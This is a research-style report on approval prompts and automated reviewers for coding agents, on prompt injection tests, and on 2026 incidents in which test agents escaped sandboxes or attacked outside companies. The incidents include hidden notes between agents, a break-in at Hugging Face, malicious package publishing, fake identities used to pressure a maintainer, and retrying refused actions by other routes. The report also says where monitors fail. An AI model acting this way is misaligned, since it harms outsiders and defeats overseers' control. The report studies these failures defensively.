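In *Auto-review*, OpenAI advises users who face too many prompts to adjust the boundary itself, for example by adding one folder the agent may write to or allowing one exact command for running tests. OpenAI warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" that a reviewer is supposed to guard. Claude Code's auto mode ignores very broad allow rules while it is active, although Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules can't be complete.

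Companies can also choose settings that individual users cannot override, as OpenAI (2026) describes doing for its own staff. Its example lets Codex run only in read-only mode or with the default sandbox, which rules out full access. Commands can reach expected websites but need approval to reach unfamiliar ones. Rules also allow common commands that only read information, such as showing a server's logs, so that developers have less reason to want looser settings.

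### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a web page, file or tool result to make an agent follow their instructions. The model receives this text in the same conversation as the user's request and may treat both as instructions. The worst result in a chatbot without tools is usually a misleading answer, but an agent with tools can act on the planted instructions.

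An attacker can steal data by planting instructions in text only if the agent reads that text, has access to private data and can send data out. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to sort through bug reports that anyone can submit, and one report tells the agent to send a private file to an outside address. Without network access, the agent might try to follow the instruction but would be unable to send the file.

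Codex's default settings weaken parts of this combination. Commands have no network access, and the separate web search tool uses an index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent doesn't fetch live pages that an attacker may have just changed. OpenAI still tells users to treat search results as untrusted. Users can also block the agent from reading files that hold passwords. In full access mode, where the agent can do the most damage, commands can use the network and web search defaults to live results.

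A misled agent without network access could still delete a project's files or add a flaw to its code. Data can also leak without an attacker. In another incident Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how often prompt injection succeeds against current coding agents. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that it did not share with Anthropic and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to irreversible and potentially harmful actions such as data theft, financial fraud or the theft of login details. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

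| Agent | Full access or bypass mode | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 attacks succeeded under full access and 42 under automated review. The model was the same, so the change in setting reduced successful attacks by more than two-thirds. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the reviewer, because Codex's automated review mode also keeps the sandbox that full access removes.

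The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even in bypass mode, so the test could provide little evidence about what auto mode added. With safeguards off, the gap between the two companies' models was larger than the gap between Codex's two settings. A model's training can therefore matter more than its permissions for this risk. This doesn't justify giving a resistant model unlimited access, since the test did not measure overeagerness or honest mistakes.

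In auto mode, no attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, the three Claude models tested. If the 720 attempts against each model were independent, the upper limit on the true success rate, at 95% confidence, would be about 3/720, or 0.4%. But the attempts consisted of ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not fully independent. If each scenario counts only once, the upper limit is about 3/72, or 4%. Both figures apply only to attacks like those in the test.

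The attacks were also fixed in advance. Their designers had tuned them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results, so none were tailored to the models being compared. A determined attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it worked on a specific model.

Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the same browser tools, which made the comparison fairer but left out the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions. This could especially affect the OpenAI result, because OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. The test used the versions of Codex and Claude Code available on 17 July 2026. OpenAI released a new version of its automated reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results in August, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new version could change them.

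Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, responded sceptically to the claims. Later in August, he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that was outside the fixed test set. Rehberger said it worked 80% of the time. The attack led to harmful code running on the machine, though it was not strictly prompt injection because the model did not follow planted instructions. Rehberger advises people who leave coding agents unattended to run them in a sandbox, restrict outgoing network access, monitor them and keep login keys and cloud credentials out of their reach.

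## What happened when security tests reached real systems

When security testers switch off a model's safeguards, safety depends largely on what the agent can reach. In 2026, agents in tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted against real companies and people. OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment. A configuration error left Anthropic's agents connected to the internet. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access but did not expect them to use it against outsiders.

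### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never planned to release. OpenAI (2026), which disclosed the incident on 21 July, said that the test prompts models to attempt advanced attacks and that it had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through a service on OpenAI's internal network that kept copies of public packages.

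The agents found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The prototype was responsible for most of this.

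The agents began misusing the package service in May by leaving notes there for one another. By 26 May some had used it to get online, and around then an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents were online again within a day.

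The sandbox failed, but people also had several chances to end the tests before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the monitor it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run, and the staff who handled the June alert chose not to. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

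Some of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to one another. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. Both findings are consistent with agents turning to forbidden methods after they run out of permitted ones. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded the prototype for probing the systems around it, and that this behaviour had become more common during one training run.

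In a follow-up experiment, OpenAI repeated the test with the scaffold and instructions that Codex customers get. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of what it was with the plain instructions used for research. A scaffold can therefore change how safely a model behaves as well as how much it achieves. The result is preliminary, and because OpenAI changed the scaffold and the instructions together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

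### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers three incidents the company found among 141,006 test runs. That search missed some transcripts, and on 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

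All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular built. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but did not specify which systems were off limits. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. They ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products, but kept their ordinary safety training.

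| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | How the model explained its target | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It reached the real internet early in the run | Part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It failed to find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | A real company taking part in the exercise | Copied user data and deleted a user account |
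| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Broke into one company's system, then stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Machines set up for the exercise | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's details |

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nobody intervened. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the time of the July disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations involved, and they had not noticed anything either.

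Anthropic is most concerned about the Mythos 5 run. The model spent hours trying to open an account on PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software. It looked for a phone number to register with and for money to pay for one. It eventually published a package, which fifteen outside systems installed. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and these outside defences seem to have protected ordinary programmers from harm.

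In July, Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 runs the most damaging because the model had reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. How much harm a model causes can differ from how badly it behaved, since it may act recklessly and affect only a malware scanner, or expose customers' records through a more understandable mistake.

The Opus 4.6 incident was partly a failure of the scaffold. Once the model realised that it had made its task impossible, it tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work because Anthropic had configured it incorrectly. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run and eventually looked for its target elsewhere.

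### The UK institute's test

AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs, to compare the ranges. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's, and it switched off the developers' filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody told the agents not to use the internet for other purposes or not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought models with safety training needed such instructions.

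In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations.

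The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of another file and opened it only inside an isolated system. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on one alert person rather than a technical barrier.

The behaviour began on 25 July and went unnoticed until 28 July. AISI was not monitoring the test itself, and found out when its general security software flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has also been looking for older cases, and iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time of the disclosure.

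Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, which brings the number of developers whose models have done this to at least four. CNN reported Meta's case in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported Google's in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

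### Different causes and different remedies

A stronger sandbox would have helped most at OpenAI, where the agents broke out of the existing one. OpenAI had allowed a single service through the boundary because agents need software packages to do realistic work, and the agents escaped through it. The company has since removed that service from the test environment and now runs risky tests inside two independent layers of network controls, so that one unknown flaw should not be enough to let agents out.

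Anthropic's agents reached real systems without having to break anything, and checking the network connection before each test would probably have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to make this check and to state limits as instructions. If a prompt says "You do not have internet access" and a connection turns out to exist, the model may conclude that whatever it can reach must be fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies in that case.

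AISI's sandbox kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, as intended, and no agent tried to break out. Harm could come only through the internet connection that AISI had approved. AISI had granted this tool access without permission rules to limit it. The institute now requires a specific reason before it gives a test internet access, and it is building finer controls over which sites an agent can reach.

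The incidents also share causes. No one with both the ability and the intention to stop the agents was watching them, and many of the agents faced tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's benchmark included problems no model had solved, two of Anthropic's models lost their targets, and an error in some of AISI's prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed.

Impossible tasks can't fully explain why agents acted against outsiders, because in some of AISI's runs the agent did so even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. Mythos 5's target at Anthropic was also still available when the model decided to publish its package. Anthropic thinks publishing such a package might even have been the intended solution if the exercise had included a simulated PyPI.

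### A fault in the models or in the tests

In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents more on the scaffold and operational mistakes than on the models' alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as their developers intend. It had accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation at face value, but by September it regretted doing so. It now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when that could hurt someone.

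To test for bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the PyPI run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised a result as real only three times, or about 1% of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to say whether each result was real, while the original model could ignore the question. Still, the original model described the result as part of a simulation in 72% of cases.

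Anthropic also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It stopped publishing by the original route completely only when a tool result explicitly identified the site as live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated site to use instead in 22% of replays.

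Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. The table shows the share of replays in which it kept interacting with the company's website after Anthropic changed what the model had read.

| What the model read | Share of replays in which it continued |
|---|---|
| The original text | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
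| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| A direct instruction from the operator to stay away | 0% |

In most of the replays with the notice, the remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages. Opus 4.7 seems to have responded to rules much more than to evidence about who might be harmed.

These results also support the view that the tests were badly designed. If a direct instruction stops an agent every time, testers who never gave one bear much of the responsibility. In these exercises, the testers told the model to break into systems but didn't specify the limits on which ones it could target. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

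Replays of the research model's run further support this explanation. In one set, Anthropic added an instruction allowing the model to end the task without penalty if the environment was broken. The model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Anthropic also replayed the run without that option, starting from the later point where the model had originally recognised a real company and stopped. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of these replays, so the good behaviour that Anthropic had praised in July may have been luck.

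Clear instructions don't always work, however. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets into the Mythos 5 run just before a harmful action, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped only 40% of the time. An instruction at the start might work better, because it could keep the model from going wrong in the first place. But an instruction that becomes much less effective within three turns is weak protection over a run of 1,800 actions.

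AISI's test gives the best evidence that the models themselves differ, because all seven had the same open internet connection and ran with the developers' filters off. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%), while the other five models never did so in 44 runs. Two things weaken the comparison. A less capable model may stay in scope only because it gets stuck earlier, and the runs were not independent, since one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. Even so, test design alone can't easily explain why Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions. Loose access made the harm possible, but Mythos 5 also appears to have been unusually prone to causing it.

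Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, but it regrets its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One version had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the training rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which staff found more useful. In later experiments, the company scored models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version with more training on such tasks averaged about 2.8.

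### The institute's replay

In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation into how alignment failures had contributed to its incident. The researchers recreated the test in a simulation and asked the model about the limits of its task. The fuller account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

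Anthropic's replays showed a similar gap between what Mythos 5 admitted and what it did. In AISI's simulation, as in the original incident, the model frequently argued that the people it was targeting were simulated. Testers therefore can't assume that a model that can recognise the harm in an attack will hold back from it.

The people in AISI's replay were simulated, as the model concluded, so an agent that attacked them harmed nobody. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because the model's reasons for its conclusion were often invalid. The original incidents support this advice because Mythos 5 made the same argument on the real internet, where it was wrong. Its claim to be in a simulation is therefore a poor guide to whether it is in one.

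### Whether other safeguards would have worked

Anthropic ran its existing safeguards over the transcripts of its first three incidents. The filters that screen its public models for cyberattacks would have blocked all three, but they would also have blocked the tests themselves. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. This makes them unsuitable for supervising authorised security tests, though they can protect the public from someone who tries to misuse the model.

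The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects the reviewer would have allowed most of the research model's actions because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the reviewer is instructed not to block. After a refusal, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company.

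A separate monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had also misled the monitor. Seeing an agent's reasoning may help a reviewer understand its actions, but may also lead the reviewer to repeat the agent's mistakes.

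OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs the company examined. Anthropic has built a monitor for agents that try to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents. Both companies were testing their own products on incidents they already understood, so the safeguards may perform worse on new ones.

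### Tests of later models

Anthropic turned the incidents into standard tests. In one, an automated tester gives the model a broken capture-the-flag exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted targets, onto a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into someone else's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, did so in 33% and 31% of runs.

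In another test, the model gets ordinary programming work that it can't finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Sonnet 4.6 did worse here even though Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models across all these tests. The tendency therefore predates Mythos 5 and also appears outside security work.

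Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight released models carried it out. Anthropic then trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewards for cheating in training contributed to the real incident, although a model deliberately trained to cheat is an extreme case.

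The absolute rates in these tests mean little, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. In the capture-the-flag test, every model that caused severe harm had correctly said that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Such a test could overstate the danger if models are more careful with systems they believe to be real, or understate it if they behave better when they think someone is assessing them.

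Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 also did better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's scale for biased reasoning, averaging about 1.6 and 1.7 compared with about 4. The improvement may be real, since Anthropic found that the score falls with more of the training it had left out of Mythos 5.

In the capture-the-flag test, the two newer models concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation. Even when they did, they were less likely than Mythos 5 to take severely harmful actions. But Anthropic warns that more capable models may learn to recognise tests and behave better only during them, which would make good results harder to trust.

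## How well people and automated reviewers catch dangerous actions

During those incidents, nobody who could have stopped the agents was watching them closely enough. In everyday coding work, an approval prompt lets a person stop a dangerous action before it runs, but only if they read the prompt and recognise the danger.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. It sees this difference as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start to approve them by reflex.

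To find out whether people notice danger, researchers need to know which actions were dangerous. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because most prompts concern routine commands. If 1 in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, which is more than people do. Plans are also easier to disagree with than commands, since a programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

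### How people supervise agents in practice

Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with its models and found that new users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By the time users had completed about 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

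These users seem to be moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. Some of the change may just be people adjusting the product to suit themselves, since Anthropic notes that Claude Code's default settings at the time required manual approval. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions prevented any harm. A person watching the screen can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong file, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone reacts.

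A survey of 203 users of coding agents suggests that people mostly step in to keep the work on track. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. When asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may simply be rarer than misunderstandings.

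Wu and colleagues also asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review. Depending on the type, 21% to 36% of respondents often did so. Reading passwords and other sensitive files was at the low end, and using the internet or connected tools was at the high end. 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review.

Respondents who checked the agent's finished code carefully were not much more careful about its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. But respondents who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of what changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands.

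Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more problems and approve more actions. Warnings alone may therefore do little to improve approval decisions.

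Wu and colleagues' survey relies on self-reports and did not ask about allow-rules, which remove some prompts altogether. Quick approval can also be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task, the time pressure and how much they trusted the agent. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only have been tired. A product that offers to stop asking after the tenth approval could gain lasting permission from a user who was only briefly tired.

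### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tested people's attention directly in a controlled study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's automated reviewer.

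The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

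If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is less than one percentage point better than auto mode alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, which is below their average, so the commands that were hard for auto mode to catch seem to have been hard for people too.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in coding agents, though part of the decline could come from differences between testers, since those who click through quickly may see more prompts. Fatigue also can't fully explain why people missed dangerous commands, because testers approved about 83% of them even early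 in a session.

With more than a thousand testers, the 95% confidence interval around 13.6% runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%, so chance is not a serious worry. It is less clear how well the study represents real work. The testers did not own the code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A programmer with a customer database at stake might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual.

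The study measured how often each reviewer stopped a dangerous command, but not how often it blocked a safe one, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured false blocks separately and found they were rare in its own employees' work. Anthropic ran the study on its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

People did much better in a different kind of test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

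Yan's test was easier than Anthropic's in several ways. It had only 18 prompts, they described each action in plain language, and more than a third concerned an action that the participant should have questioned. In Anthropic's study, a single dangerous command appeared among many routine ones. Most of the unrequested actions in Yan's test were mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, so some participants may have approved them because they liked the idea. Together, the studies suggest that people review better when prompts are few and clear, but the studies differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters.

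Yan also tested a system in which a model allowed some actions itself and referred the rest to the participant. The model correctly referred all 7 unrequested actions, but participants then approved 46% of them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who reviewed each action individually. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions, and they usually approved the actions when asked.

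### How the automated reviewers decide

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both use a separate model to decide whether to approve an action. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer is separate because the main agent, whose job is to finish the task, may come to treat an approval rule as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

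In auto mode, actions that only read information run without review, as do edits to files inside the project, which a programmer can usually undo. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the reviewer. According to Anthropic, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again, reasoning step by step, before it decides. This second check prevents many harmless actions from being blocked, and it adds little computation because most actions never reach it.

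The reviewer judges whether the user authorised the specific action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of a project's code), and the agent tries to delete some on a shared server. The reviewer should block the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and deleting the shared ones could be hard to reverse.

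Auto-review has a narrower scope, covering only requests to cross the sandbox boundary or do anything else that would normally need a person's approval. Actions Codex can already take inside the sandbox run unreviewed. The reviewer weighs what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action, and it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
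|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing within the project | Requests that would otherwise pause for a person |
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | A shortened conversation, including relevant tool results and the agent's visible updates |
| What it does not read | The agent's own messages and the results of its tools | The agent's hidden reasoning |
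| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The Mythos 5 incident supports this choice, since the model's written reasoning misled a monitor. Anthropic also withholds tool results because they may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those results before they reach the main agent. When Anthropic tried giving the reviewer both the messages and the tool results, the reviewer was worse at catching overeager actions.

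A reviewer that can't see tool results may not know what an action would affect. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4812, the reviewer can't see the earlier result that showed whose job it was. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, using a test reviewer that they ran with several models. Even when the user's request stated clearly which jobs the agent could cancel, the reviewer approved 60% of the wrong cancellations without tool results, but only 4% with them.

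Auto-review reads tool results and can look up missing facts, although OpenAI says it rarely does. This gives it more information but also exposes it to whatever those results contain. Anthropic has since moved partly towards this approach by giving its reviewer selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), by Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI models and the software that monitors them, still lists what a reviewer should see as a difficult choice for developers.

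### What happens after a refusal

The agent normally keeps working after the reviewer refuses an action. Claude Code and Codex both tell it why the reviewer refused and instruct it to find a safer way to proceed, without trying to reach the same result by another route. Some models try anyway, so both products limit the number of refusals. At the limit, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present, and Codex ends the current turn.

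A user can approve an action that Auto-review blocked, but the approval covers only that exact action and one retry. The reviewer then checks the action again, taking the approval into account, and can still refuse if the policy forbids that kind of action even with the user's consent. Auto mode also has a category of actions that its reviewer should never approve, such as sending private code or passwords to outsiders. To run one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

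Sending people only the hardest cases should reduce fatigue, but they may also need a clearer explanation of the danger. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that a model had flagged for them, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts.

### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with the snapshot mentioned earlier, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Manual mode would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them (99%) and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

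The number of interruptions therefore fell from 720 to 3, a factor of 240, which OpenAI rounds to "roughly 200x". The snapshot measures convenience. It does not show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous, or whether the 7 refusals were correct.

To estimate how much Auto-review misses, OpenAI built test cases that it should refuse. OpenAI reports that Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions, such as sending data somewhere the user did not intend or weakening security settings. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections in the attack categories OpenAI counted, and 90.2% when OpenAI also included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says Auto-review allowed those extra cases mostly because it judged them not serious enough to refuse, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

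On a third test, the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark, the reviewer caught 96.1% of runs. The test counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, which is easier than catching every dangerous action. In a real run, a refusal after the harmful step would come too late to prevent it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many dangerous requests got through in the snapshot. If all 7 refusals were right and recall on real work was also 90.3%, there were about 7.8 dangerous requests (7 ÷ 0.903), and fewer than one got through. If recall on real work was only 50%, there were 14, and 7 got through. The counts of approvals and refusals would be the same either way, so the estimate depends on how closely the test cases resemble agents' real work. OpenAI created many of its test cases because serious mistakes are too rare in its ordinary traffic to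 provide enough examples.

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic published auto mode's error rates when it explained the design. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 overeager actions from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data.

The 17% figure is the most realistic of these because the agents had actually attempted the actions, but a sample of 52 is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

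The quick first decision alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. In 10,000 ordinary actions, that is 850 needless refusals, and the second look cuts them to 40. Anthropic accepted missing more overeager actions in return for far fewer interruptions. A company that runs agents on critical systems might prefer to catch more overeager actions and accept the extra interruptions.

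Auto mode improved after outside testing. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

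The result on unseen attacks matters most, because Anthropic could have tuned the reviewer to the attacks shared with it. If the old version missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the reported changes imply a new miss rate of about 7.8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the remaining 88%), so the improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic saw. Anthropic warns that 7% should not be read as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to expose the reviewer's weaknesses and were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted.

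Anthropic also looked for signs of harm in real use, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The sessions came from accounts whose owners allow the company to use their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

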